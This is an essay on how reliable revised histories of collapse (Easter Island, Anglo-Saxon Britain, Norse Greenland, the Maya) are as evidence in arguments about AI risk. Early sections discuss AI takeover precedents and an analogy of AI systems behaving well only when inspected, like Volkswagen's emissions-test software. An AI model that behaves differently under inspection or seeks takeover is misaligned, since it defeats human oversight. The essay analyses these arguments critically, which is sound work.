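# How reliable are contested histories of collapse as evidence about AI risk?

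## How do arguments about AI risk use history?

People who expect disaster from artificial intelligence often cite conquered empires, extinct species and societies that ruined their own land. Those who think the alarm is mistaken cite earlier inventions that people feared and then lived with comfortably. Both sides turn to history because they disagree about superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), which does not yet exist. Historians, archaeologists and geneticists have revised some of these stories, but people who write about AI do not always learn of the revisions.

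In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, the Smith College economist James Miller collects past disasters that resemble the ways a superintelligence might go wrong. In a passage on felled forests and exhausted soils, he cites "the canonical story of Easter Island". In that story, the islanders cut down their trees, ran short of food, turned on one another and lost most of their population in the 1600s. Scholars call this ecocide, the claim that a society destroyed the environment it lived on and collapsed as a result. Sixteen months earlier, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) had rejected the population crash in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, based on the genomes of 15 islanders, though they accepted that people deforested the island.

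In that sentence, Miller claims only that short-term extraction can ruin the land a society depends on, and the loss of Easter Island's forest supports that claim. But readers who know the standard story will also think of the famine and the population crash, and the crash is now in doubt. Easter Island is a contested story, meaning one where specialists now disagree about what happened or why, or where most have abandoned the standard account of either. How much an argument weakens when one of its stories becomes contested depends on what the argument uses the story for.

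### Why the argument turns to the past

Miller explains in his first sentence why he turns to history. Superintelligence has never existed, so people can easily dismiss warnings about it as fearmongering, and a precedent makes the warnings harder to dismiss. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, Iskander Rehman, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, describes other commentators turning to history too. Some compare AI with the printing press, which sped up innovation but also helped to inflame Europe's wars of religion. Others prefer the combustion engine or nuclear weapons, and people who start from different comparisons will worry about different things. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Rehman quotes, expects a messy mixture of printing press, steam engine and atomic bomb.

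All of these are historical analogies, which are inferences from one or a few past cases to a new case that the writer believes shares the features that mattered. Forecasters also estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case by counting how often it occurred in comparable past cases. Those past cases are the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome among them is the base rate. If 4 of 20 comparable dams failed in their first decade, the base rate is 20%, and a forecaster would start from that figure before looking at the particular dam. Forecasting from similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand is called taking the outside view.

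Most of these writers are concerned with an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over resources and institutions against human wishes, but usage varies. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who made one of the few attempts to estimate base rates for the subject, uses "takeover" for whatever share of humanity's resources AI ends up controlling. He points out in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) that a takeover in this sense could even leave humanity better off.

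### Miller's catalogue of precedents

Miller's essay covers thirteen risks and gives several precedents for each. His precedents for takeover include the British colonisation of Australia, Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and the East India Company. He illustrates the danger of arming a servant stronger than its master with Rome's Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned the imperial throne, and the Wagner Group's mutiny of 2023. His example of systems that behave well only under inspection is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote engine software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the car cleanly only during the test. Other risks include competitive races to the bottom, for which he cites Easter Island, and systems so entangled in daily life that nobody dares to switch them off. Many of the precedents come from biology, including cancers, cuckoos and a fungus that steers the ants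 it infects.

Miller wrote all this with extensive help from AI and says he could not have done it without that help. He told a reader he had used ChatGPT and Gemini, and recommended consulting both because their errors seemed to him surprisingly uncorrelated.

The sharpest objection came from a reader on LessWrong, the discussion forum where Miller reposted the essay, who asked about the times when biology and society fight such threats off. Parasites and cancer have not stopped life from flourishing. Most governments are not controlled by their own guards, and most companies serve their shareholders tolerably well. The reader argued that a list of failures makes a weak case unless the writer also shows why the defences that worked elsewhere would not work against a superintelligence. Miller agreed that the essay "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

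How much Miller conceded depends on which of his claims is meant. He says that patterns like those in the AI warnings have already caused serious harm, and successful defences elsewhere don't change that. But he also writes that history "often" shows the stronger party dictating the future. A list of the stronger party's victories can't support that claim about frequency, because it leaves out the cases where the weaker party held out. Nor could the list support an estimate of humanity's chances of survival, whether high or low, such as the ten to forty per cent that Miller cautiously gave in an earlier paper, *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*

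### Five jobs for a historical case

Distinguishing between the ways writers use a precedent clears up much of the confusion. A past case can prove that something is possible, contribute to a base rate, provide evidence for a causal mechanism, help estimate size or speed, or just illustrate an idea. Writers seldom say which use they intend, and the same story may serve several of these purposes in one paragraph.

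An existence proof is a single past case that shows something can happen, with no claim about how often. The best-known example about AI is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), which responds to the view that an AI would need god-like powers, greater than those of the rest of the world combined, before it could take over. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million. Pizarro had 168 soldiers. Afonso, the Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand. Kokotajlo infers that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and that takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people suppose. He adds that the cases are at most suggestive and prove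 nothing about AI.

An existence proof needs only one sound case, so an argument that has only one fails if historians reject it. Kokotajlo's argument is less vulnerable because he has three cases. But specialists can also undermine an existence proof by changing their minds about an event's cause, even if they still agree that it happened. Kokotajlo's readers objected that smallpox was responsible for much of the Spaniards' success. If they were right, Mexico shows only that a small force can conquer an empire during an epidemic. Kokotajlo at first accepted a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests.

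Estimating base rates requires much more of the historical record. Freitas-Groff gathered several reference classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong, including the appearance of newly intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, earlier inventions and defective products. Depending on how he combined them, his estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He offers these as starting points to adjust in light of other arguments.

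Freitas-Groff estimates the risk from a new threatening invention by counting past ones. None has yet wiped out humanity, but the record is too short to conclude that the risk is zero. He therefore begins with a standard statistical assumption, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one kills everybody is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or about 6% for 7 inventions and about 0.6% for 81. His own estimates for threatening inventions range from 0.61% to 6.33%, and he concedes that he decided subjectively which inventions counted as threatening.

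When an argument uses history to estimate how often an outcome such as collapse occurs, the cases where it didn't happen matter as much as the cases where it did. One false story changes the rate by one percentage point in a set of a hundred cases, but by twenty in a set of five. Selection on the outcome, which means collecting only cases where the outcome happened, is a more serious problem because it hides how often the outcome didn't happen. A writer can make this mistake even if every story is accurate.

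A writer who uses a precedent as evidence for a mechanism is claiming that a certain cause produces a certain effect and will do so in AI too. Miller, for example, cites a Soviet nail factory that made a few enormous, useless nails because planners set its targets by weight. The mechanism is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and Miller expects an AI that pursues a badly chosen score to go wrong in the same way. This kind of argument requires the history to be right about the cause as well as the event.

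In the nail factory's case, it is doubtful that the event even happened. A commenter traced the giant nail to a 1954 cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. Miller replied that he was a PhD economist and had heard the example many times, which suggests that repetition helps such stories last. A real factory may have inspired the cartoon, but the cartoon is poor evidence that one did. The same commenter offered a replacement, the "Ryazan miracle", in which a party official named Larionov, chasing a meat target, had almost all the cattle slaughtered and then promised even more beef for the following year. The mechanism therefore still has support without the nail story. A claim about a mechanism can survive the loss of one example when other, better-documented cases show the same cause at work.

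Miller's essay uses Easter Island in this way. He links short-term extraction to ruined land, and the island's deforestation still supports that link. Readers tend to add that ruined land leads to a dying population, but they can no longer cite a crash in the 1600s as evidence.

Estimates of size or speed depend on figures, so they can mislead even when nobody disputes the underlying events. In *The Boring Truth About AI*, published in Project Syndicate in April 2024, the business scholar Amar Bhidé argued that transformative technologies, from steam engines to antibiotics, developed gradually and that AI would do the same. Nobody doubts that steam engines spread, but his argument also depends on when they became useful, how long factories took to adopt them, and whether later inventions kept to the same pace. It depends on the choice of comparison too, because Bhidé sets nuclear weapons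 aside as unlike AI, and they are the obvious candidate for a fast case. Freitas-Groff estimates size from measures such as the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and corporations hold. He derives a range of 5% to 60% for the share of present human resources that AI might come to control. An error in any of those measures carries over into the estimate, whether or not the accompanying historical account is true.

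The remaining use is illustration, which hardly depends on whether the history is accurate. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter did too. Rehman notes that people who discuss AI often use the myth to explain how a system could fulfil an instruction literally and disastrously. The explanation works even though the story never happened. The nail factory story can also still serve as an illustration, since even the commenter who debunked it thought it illustrated Goodhart's law well.

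Readers may mistake illustrations for evidence. Several dozen vivid stories in a row feel like proof, even where each was included only to make an abstract idea clear. Rehman himself advises letting analogies open up possibilities "rather than dictate clear probabilities". Miller wants more from his analogies. He closes by asking whether people will admire the precedents as cautionary tales or treat them as urgent warnings that should change what gets built and how fast, but a story that only illustrates an idea cannot justify those changes.

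### Sceptics argue from history too

Writers who think the alarm is overdone rely on history at least as heavily, usually as a base rate for how often such fears come true. Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, writes that "history teaches" that fears of technology destroying jobs are usually misplaced, and gives the mechanisation of farming as his example. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares fear of AI to earlier predictions of doom from nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes furthest, claiming that the fear of AI is the latest in a series of panics and that every earlier one proved wrong.

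"Usually" and "every one" are claims about frequency, like Miller's "often", so they also need a complete list of cases to support them. A collection of false alarms leaves out the warnings that came true, much as a collection of conquests leaves out the invaders who went home. The individual stories need checking as well. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, recalls that in 1946 Einstein's committee of atomic scientists warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and answers that they have not. The prediction has failed so far, but it is harder to say whether the warning was a false alarm. Eighty years without a nuclear war could mean that the danger was always small, that the world was lucky, or that frightened people took precautions, and only the first would help Miron's case.

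## What happened on Easter Island?

Easter Island, which its people call Rapa Nui, covers about 164 square kilometres in the South Pacific. South America lies 3,700 km to the east, and the nearest inhabited island is more than 1,900 km away. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1200. Their descendants, the Rapanui, carved hundreds of giant stone statues called moai and built stone platforms called ahu. Dutch sailors who landed in 1722 found very few trees. European visitors that century estimated the population at between 1,500 and 3,000.

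The geographer Jared Diamond gave the best-known explanation of that scene in his 2005 book *Collapse*. He popularised a version of the ecocide story in which the population peaked at about 15,000, the islanders felled trees partly to move the statues, and the fighting led to cannibalism. In a review that Newspaper Rock (2011) reposted, the journalist Charles Mann quotes Diamond calling the island "the clearest example of a society that destroyed itself by overexploiting its own resources".

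Diamond claims that the population was large, that people destroyed the forest, that famine and war followed, and that the population crashed before Europeans came. Different evidence bears on each claim, and some could be true while others are false.

### How many people lived there?

If the island never held many more than 3,000 people, the Dutch saw a population near its peak and there was no great crash to explain. Nobody counted the islanders before 1722, so researchers have tried to estimate how many people the land could feed.

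Rapanui farmers spread broken rock over their fields and dug it into the soil. The rock held in moisture, evened out the temperature and released nutrients. An earlier satellite survey had estimated that these rock gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres. Other researchers used that survey to estimate that the island could feed about 3,500 people on sweet potatoes if the soil held little nitrogen, and about 17,500 if it held plenty.

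Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, repeated the survey with shortwave-infrared images, in which gardens stand out more clearly from natural rock. They trained a machine-learning model on gardens that archaeologists had recorded on the ground, then applied it to the images. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. Some of what the earlier survey had counted was roads, lava flows and ordinary vegetation. They calculated that the gardens alone could have fed about 2,000 people on average and 3,901 at most. Adding half as much again for seafood and other crops gave about 3,000, close to the early European estimates.

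That calculation seems to contain a tenfold error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but Davis and colleagues multiplied their crop yields by 760. They seem to have meant the smaller area, because they also describe it as about a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate. With 76 hectares, the gardens could have fed at most about 390 people, and the figure of 3,000 becomes 300. European visitors met several times that many people, so the islanders must have got most of their food from the sea, ordinary fields, or other gardens that later building and farming destroyed.

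The survey therefore can't establish a maximum population, but it weakens the estimate of 17,500, which relied on a far larger area of gardens. A peak of 15,000 remains possible, but nobody has produced good evidence for it. The low counts Europeans recorded would fit either a small, stable population or the survivors of a large one.

### What happened to the forest?

The forest certainly disappeared. Pollen from the island's lakes shows that a giant palm, now extinct, once dominated the landscape. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) estimates that there were 15 million palms before people came, compared with the few isolated trees that Europeans saw in 1722. Researchers disagree about how much of the deforestation people caused directly.

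People certainly burned and felled some of the forest. Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork of Kiel University excavated soils across the island and dated charcoal from the clearing. *Chronology, deforestation, and "collapse"* (2007), by the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, compiled 42 radiocarbon dates on deforestation and erosion, including some from Mieth and Bork's work. Hunt and Lipo also used eight new dates from the beach at Anakena to redate the first settlement to about 1200. Their chronology leaves only about five centuries between the first settlers and the arrival of the Dutch, whereas the popular story had assumed more than a thousand years of population growth before the disaster.

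Hunt and Lipo think rats did much of the damage. The Polynesian rat arrived with the settlers on an island with no natural predators and millions of palms that dropped edible nuts. Other researchers had already concluded that the same species destroyed the palm forest of a coastal plain on O'ahu, in Hawaii, before people burned or felled it.

Hunt and Lipo (2025) turned the argument into an ecological model in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*. In the model, a single pair of rats multiplies to more than 11 million in under 50 years, and the palms can no longer replace themselves if rats eat 95% of the seeds. Eating seeds doesn't kill grown trees, so rats alone would have left an ageing forest standing until the old palms died. Hunt and Lipo therefore conclude that rats and human clearing together caused the deforestation. Binghamton University, where Lipo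 teaches, says the rats may have had the greater role.

The model's result depends on an assumption about how many seeds the rats ate, and Diamond had already disputed that part of the argument in 2011. SourceWatch's *Easter Island (parable) arguments* lists his objections. Most of the hundreds of other Polynesian islands also had rats but did not lose their forests. Archaeologists have found stumps of felled trees. Diamond also cited palm seeds preserved outside caves, which Mieth and Bork had studied. Most of these seeds seem to have escaped the rats. Hunt and Lipo reply that every island is different. That is fair, since Rapa Nui is small, remote and poor in species, but it doesn't establish that rats ate 95% of the seeds there. According to RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*, Diamond reported that other archaeologists considered Hunt and Lipo "transparently wrong".

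Paul Bahn and John Flenley, whose 1992 book helped to popularise the island as a warning, replied more simply that they had written about rats themselves, and that people were primarily to blame either way because the rats came with the settlers. That seems right about blame, but the lesson to draw depends on the cause. Cutting a forest faster than it grows back is short-term extraction, while bringing in an animal that eats the seeds is an accident, or at most carelessness. The evidence points to a mixture of the two, and nobody has yet convincingly measured how much each contributed.

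### Did famine and war follow?

The evidence for famine and war is the weakest part of the account. Diamond drew partly on the islanders' oral traditions. Savage Minds' *Easter Island genocide or ecocide* (2005) reports the anthropologist Benny Peiser's criticisms that archaeologists had found no evidence of starvation or cannibalism and that collectors recorded most of the stories in the nineteenth century. By then, slave raids and disease had removed the keepers of the island's folklore, and other Polynesians had moved in.

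*Rats and Europeans* (2006), a later post on the same blog, Savage Minds, warned that Peiser's critique contained errors about Diamond's argument and that the journal that published it seemed hostile to environmentalism. Peiser's flat statement that no evidence exists therefore deserves some caution. Regardless of his reliability, the folklore's late date makes it poor evidence about the 1600s.

Bones are more direct evidence of what people ate. Davis and colleagues cite estimates that 35 to 45% of the islanders' diet came from the sea, so people kept catching fish without large timber for canoes. Jarman, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)*, interpreted the chemistry of islanders' remains as a sign of adaptation and resilience. This kind of chemistry is better evidence of the proportions of different foods than of how much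 people had to eat, so it can't rule out hungry years. Losing the palms didn't necessarily mean losing food, because cleared ground became gardens and there is no evidence that palms had been an important part of the diet.

Still, the islanders' society did change in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. They built fewer platforms. Their spiritual centre moved from Rano Raraku, the crater where they quarried the statues, to another crater, Rano Kao. In a new tradition called Tangata Manu, men could win chiefly power through a ritual athletic contest instead of inheriting it. Believers in ecocide took the end of statue carving as a sign of social breakdown, but a long drought is now another possible explanation.

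*Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs past rainfall from leaf wax preserved in two wetlands. Plants make the wax with hydrogen from the water they take up. On Rapa Nui, years with more big storms bring rain with a smaller share of heavy hydrogen, so wax with a larger share points to drier conditions. In both wetlands, the share of heavy hydrogen in the wax rose around 1550 and stayed high. In modern measurements, the heavy-hydrogen value falls by about 1.4 parts per thousand for every extra 100 mm of annual rain. The team used that relationship to estimate a rainfall deficit of roughly 600 to 800 mm a year, lasting until at least the early 1700s. The island now gets about 1,100 mm a year, and a recent drought that dried out the lake at Rano Raraku had a deficit of only 370 mm.

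The drought's existence is better established than its size. In the modern data, rainfall accounts for only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in the hydrogen signal. At Rano Kao, evaporation from the lake would also have increased the proportion of heavy hydrogen in the wax, so some of the apparent loss of rain there may be evaporation. Redmond Stein, the lead author, called the magnitude a rough estimate in an interview for Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025).

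The palaeoecologist Valentí Rull, one of Stein's co-authors, had earlier proposed that climate, forest loss and human activity together changed Rapanui society. Much of that proposal remains unsettled. Researchers still debate whether the islanders stopped building statues and platforms or just built fewer, and they don't know whether the drought mattered mainly through its effect on drinking water, soil erosion or harvests. Rull has also argued that drought drove people from the coast towards Rano Kao, but radiocarbon dates from coastal settlements show no matching decline in activity. Stein said the research was "not intended to produce a new parable for the modern times".

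### Did the population crash before 1722?

The best evidence on the crash comes from the DNA study mentioned in the previous section, in which Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 people whose remains are in a Paris museum. Radiocarbon dates put the remains broadly between 1670 and 1950, but collectors had taken 11 by 1877 and the other four by 1935. The team thinks it unlikely that any of the 15 were born after the disasters of the 1860s. These people would have descended from islanders who lived through the 1600s, so a severe crash in that century should be detectable in their DNA.

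Geneticists can estimate past population size because parents pass on DNA in long blocks, which break up and recombine over the generations. In a small population everyone shares many recent ancestors, and certain genetic variants turn up together more often than chance would predict. The pattern of these associations along the chromosomes shows roughly how small the population was and how many generations ago. This gives the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised breeding population that would produce the same pattern. Effective size is hard to convert into a count of actual people, so the team relied on how it changed over time. It was lowest about 28 generations, or 800 years, before the 15 were born, roughly when settlers first arrived, and then rose steadily.

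Since several histories can produce similar curves, the team also simulated genomes under many possible histories. Each simulation included a bottleneck, or sharp fall in population, at settlement, and could include another in the 1600s. The researchers varied the timing and depth of the bottlenecks and the growth rate between them, then compared the simulated curves with the real one. The best match had no second bottleneck. Histories in which the population fell to 10 to 50% of its earlier size in the 1600s did not fit the data. The standard story is within that range, because a drop from 15,000 people to between 1,500 and 3,000 is a fall to 10 to 20%.

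The simulations do not exclude a smaller loss, such as a disaster that killed a third of the islanders. A second test, based on stretches of DNA where a person's two copies are identical, was less sensitive and ruled out only falls to a fifth of the population or less. Genomes also cannot show whether people went hungry, fought wars or damaged their land.

Archaeologists have approached the same question by counting radiocarbon dates. More people burn more wood and leave more rubbish, so the number of dated remains from a period gives a rough idea of how many people were alive. In *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) applied this method to 244 dates and found population declines at about 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. Theirs is the most serious recent case for a decline before European contact, though they link the declines to a drier climate as well as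 the clearing of palm forest.

A year later, DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, argued that the declines came from the method. Researchers convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar years with an uneven calibration curve. Where the curve is steep, as it is just before 1500, the usual procedure can create a false spike followed by a false fall. DiNapoli and colleagues also objected that Lima's team had treated Anakena as about 15 separate sites and had included some 70 dates from ceremonial contexts, despite agreeing that ceremonial building doesn't track population.

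For their own analysis, DiNapoli and colleagues kept 201 dates from 47 locations and used a standard model of population growth:

N(t) = N(t−1) × exp{r × [1 − N(t−1)/K(t−1)]}

Here N is the population, r is its natural growth rate and K is the number of people the island can support. K is constant in the simplest version, and in the other three it can vary with palm cover, a climate index, or both. For each version, the researchers tried 250,000 combinations of settings, simulated the radiocarbon dates each would produce, and kept the 1,000 that best matched the real dates. In all four versions, the population grew steadily until Europeans arrived.

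DiNapoli and colleagues' analysis is too limited to support their conclusion that they have falsified claims of a decline before contact. They had too few dates to tell whether palm cover and climate mattered. Their models could also show a decline only if it followed the palm or climate record, so they did not test, for example, a sudden crash from war. They do show that Lima's declines need not be real, and that the radiocarbon record gives no good reason to believe in a crash.

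Hunt and Lipo co-wrote the garden survey, the bone study, the radiocarbon analysis and the rat model, so those four papers are less independent than they look. Moreno-Mayar's genome study should carry the most weight because it came from a different group and used a different kind of data. It makes a crash of half the population or more in the 1600s very unlikely.

### The collapse after Europeans came

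Rapa Nui's population collapsed in the nineteenth century. European visitors had already killed islanders and brought new diseases when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the population in the 1860s. International protests led to the return of only a few, and a smallpox outbreak followed. About 110 people remained. If there had been 3,000 before the raids, more than 95% were gone, a worse loss than the one Diamond placed in the 1600s. Hunt and Lipo (2009), in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "Ecocide"*, argue that deforestation and this collapse happened at different times and had different causes.

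Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010) describes a book of the same name whose contributors prefer to speak of resilience, since the Maya and the Easter Islanders are still here. Diamond replied that it made no sense to call "heart-warmingly resilient a society in which everyone ends up dead". That objection is fair for a society that really did die out, but the Rapanui were alive in 1722, with no sign of a recent crash, and it was mostly outsiders who later brought them close to extinction. His objection is still a useful reminder that the islanders' survival doesn't mean the loss of their forest did them no harm.

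### What remains of the warning?

Of Diamond's four claims, only the near-total loss of the forest is well supported, and rats contributed to that loss along with people. The large population is unproven, the evidence for famine and war is poor, and the genome study's results are inconsistent with a crash on the scale he described. The island is still evidence that people may permanently lose a resource they depend on, but not that such a loss makes a society collapse, because the Rapanui went on farming and fishing after most of the trees had gone. For an argument like Miller's, about extraction ruining land, even "ruined" may be too strong, since much of the cleared land became productive gardens.

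The story of a population crash persists in other disciplines. Economists and mathematicians built simple models in which a growing population exhausts its resources and then shrinks, and several used Easter Island as their example. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) accepts that later research has disproved the supposed decline, but defends an early model of this kind because it can produce either a collapse or a stable society. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but a model that allows both outcomes can't show which one happened. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) still treats the islanders' collapse as an established fact.

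Discover's *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable* suggests that Diamond's larger message may still have some merit, even though Easter Island no longer illustrates it. A writer who wants to make that argument needs a better-documented example, and the cod fishery off Newfoundland is an obvious candidate.

Europeans fished the northern cod there for more than four centuries. After large factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s and 1960s, the annual catch rose to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell steeply. Canada pushed most foreign fleets out in 1977 but expanded its own. During the 1980s government scientists overestimated the stock, partly because trawlers kept making good catches from the remaining dense schools. By July 1992, when the government closed the fishery, only a few per cent of the earlier stock remained. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. Officials had expected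 the closure to last two years, but Canada did not allow a commercial catch again until 2024, and then only a small one.

This case is much stronger evidence for the mechanism than Easter Island. Catch records, scientific surveys and written decisions document the fishing and the losses directly, whereas researchers have to infer much of what happened on Easter Island from evidence such as pollen and genomes. Scientists still argue about how much unusually cold water contributed, but few doubt that overfishing was a major cause. The episode also shows that people can exhaust a resource even when a modern government is monitoring it and setting limits, which the Easter Island story could not show.

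But the collapse of the cod fishery doesn't show that short-term extraction destroys whole societies either. Newfoundland and Labrador lost about a tenth of its population during the 1990s, mostly because people moved away, and many fishing villages never recovered, but the province did not collapse. The Canadian government paid compensation and funded retraining, and fishers turned to crab and shrimp, which before long earned more than the cod had. The fishery can replace Easter Island only as evidence that short-term extraction destroys resources and the livelihoods that depend on them.

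## Which other collapse stories have been revised?

The population crash of the 1600s, the central event in the Easter Island story, probably never happened. In other cases, specialists may accept that the event happened but change its cause, or find that it took longer and affected a smaller area than people had assumed. Some revisions are also disputed, so a writer who adopts the new version may only be replacing one doubtful claim with another.

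These differences matter to anyone who cites the story. A claim about speed, for example, fails if the supposed sudden fall took two centuries.

### Did hired Saxons seize Britain?

Miller's essay includes post-Roman Britain among its warnings about hired power. In his version, British rulers hired Saxon, Angle and Jutish warriors after the legions left in the fifth century, fell behind on the payments, and lost lowland Britain when the warriors revolted. The story goes back to Gildas, a British cleric who was probably writing several decades after the events, in a work denouncing his countrymen's sins. Bede, an English monk, retold it in the eighth century.

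Archaeologists came to distrust the story of an Anglo-Saxon invasion of Britain. Bede wrote that Jutes settled Kent, for example, but early finds from Kent look more like those of France and southern Germany than those of Denmark. From the 1960s many archaeologists rejected the idea of an invasion altogether. They thought that a few small warbands had arrived and that the Britons had adopted their language and customs.

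Gretzinger, Sayer and colleagues (2022), in *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*, tested whether a large migration took place, using DNA from 460 medieval people, 278 of them from England. They estimated how much of each person's ancestry resembled that of present-day northern Germans and Danes, and how much that of the Irish, Scots and Welsh. The continental share averaged about 1% in Iron Age England and 76% in the early medieval cemeteries. There was a large migration, and the archaeologists who had dismissed it were wrong.

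*A 3D basicranial shape-based assessment of local and continental northwest European ancestry*, an earlier study of skull shapes, notes that chemical traces in teeth had instead suggested only a few migrants. But these traces show where a person grew up, so the English-born grandchildren of migrants would look local.

The migration that Gretzinger and colleagues found still differs from the one in Miller's essay. It began in late Roman times, continued into the eighth century and beyond, and included women as well as men. At Dover Buckland, a cemetery in Kent, one family had only continental ancestry for several generations until a woman of wholly local descent joined it and had two daughters. Men of local ancestry were as likely to be buried with weapons as men of continental ancestry. One man of almost entirely local descent was buried under a barrow with a seax, a single-edged blade. The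 graves would probably look different if a foreign army had seized the country and kept the weapons for itself.

The 76% figure comes from cemeteries mostly in the south and east, and at Worth Matravers in Dorset the continental share was below 6%. DNA also can't show who was paid to fight, so some British ruler may well have hired Saxons and regretted it. But Miller's example works only if the revolt is why the Britons lost control. Families who kept crossing the North Sea for centuries are a better example of gradual displacement than of betrayal by mercenaries. His warning about armed servants would lose little if he dropped the Saxons and relied on Rome's Praetorian Guard, which is much better documented.

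### Why did Norse Greenland end?

Norse farmers settled southern Greenland in the late tenth century. The smaller Western Settlement was empty by about 1400. The last written record of the Eastern Settlement is of a wedding in 1408, and within a few decades its people had gone too. Nobody disputes this outcome. Diamond blamed the settlers for much of it, arguing that they stripped the turf, spent scarce resources on cattle and churches, refused to eat fish and learned nothing from the Inuit, and that the last of them starved.

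The settlers adapted more than that suggests. Isotopes in their bones indicate that food from the sea, much of it seal, rose from roughly a fifth of their diet in the early years to as much as four-fifths near the end. Diamond knew they ate seals, so his complaint is narrower than his critics sometimes imply. He thought the settlers should also have fished and copied the Inuit methods of hunting ringed seals in winter.

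Diamond based his claim that the Greenland Norse starved on signs of a desperate last winter, such as butchered hunting dogs at a farm in the Western Settlement. McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010), in *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse*, reply that Niels Lynnerup's study of the Norse skeletons contains no evidence of starvation. Lynnerup told one of them that he had no idea what Diamond could be referring to. The lack of skeletal evidence weakens Diamond's claim but doesn't disprove it, because people who die of hunger within a few months may show no sign of it in their bones.

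Researchers have found other pressures on the Norse settlements in Greenland. Greenland supplied most of western Europe's walrus ivory for more than two centuries. Later tusks came from smaller animals, and hunters travelled farther north for them, which suggests they were depleting the herds. European buyers were also turning to elephant ivory. The growing ice sheet pressed down the land and pulled water towards it, so the sea rose by as much as three metres during the Norse period and flooded some coastal pasture. Lake sediments near the Eastern Settlement show a long drying trend but little cooling, so a shortage of winter hay may have been a bigger problem than cold.

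Most specialists now favour some combination of these causes, and many think people left gradually over several generations. Nobody knows how many left and how many died there. According to Savage Minds, the historian J. R. McNeill pointed out that Norse Greenland lasted longer than any of the modern societies Diamond counts as successes.

Norse Greenland still shows that a long-established community can disappear completely, but it is poor evidence that cultural stubbornness was the reason. The newer research better supports a warning about small communities that depend on one export to distant buyers. If the hunters did deplete the walrus, though, part of Diamond's argument about overused resources would hold for a different reason than he gave.

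### How much of the Maya world collapsed?

Between about 750 and 1000, people left the Maya cities across much of the southern lowlands, and royal government ended there. In the popular story, drought caused this collapse in the ninth century. But some cities in the drier north grew while the southern ones emptied, which is hard to explain by drought alone.

The best rainfall record yet comes from a stalagmite in a cave in north-west Yucatán. The stalagmite grew about a millimetre a year in visible layers. In *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) took about a dozen samples from each layer, so they could judge each summer's rain separately. The calcite contains a larger share of heavy oxygen in dry years. They found eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the summer rains were unusually weak for at least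 three years in a row. One lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942. Local records from 1500 to 1900 contain no drought longer than ten years.

Two large cities near the cave fared differently. Uxmal's dated inscriptions all come from 895 to 907, during a run of droughts, and its political system seems to have ended around 950. Chichén Itzá recovered and flourished into the late 900s, perhaps because it collected tribute over a wide area and traded maize for more durable goods from central Mexico. It declined in the early eleventh century, during an even worse drought that appears in another cave record, from Belize.

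James and colleagues could count the length of each drought almost to the year, but they could date the whole sequence only to within six years. Uxmal's last inscription dates from two years after one drought and five years before the next, so an error within that margin could put the inscription inside either drought. Abandonment dates are usually much less precise, so the match between droughts and declines is suggestive at best.

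The record also starts more than a century after the troubles began in the south. For the earlier period, *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* reports severe drought in Belize between 700 and 800, and rainy seasons that became harder to predict. Farmers who plant just before the rains can lose a crop even in a wet year if the rain comes at the wrong time.

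At Itzan, in the south-west, there may have been no drought. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, studied a mud core from the lake beside the city. They measured hydrogen in leaf wax, as Stein's team did on Rapa Nui. They also measured residues of human faeces, which give a rough guide to how many people lived nearby. The residues fell abruptly between about 810 and 950, but the leaf wax showed no matching dry period. The leaf-wax record from Lake Salpetén, only 95 km away, varied more than twice as much.

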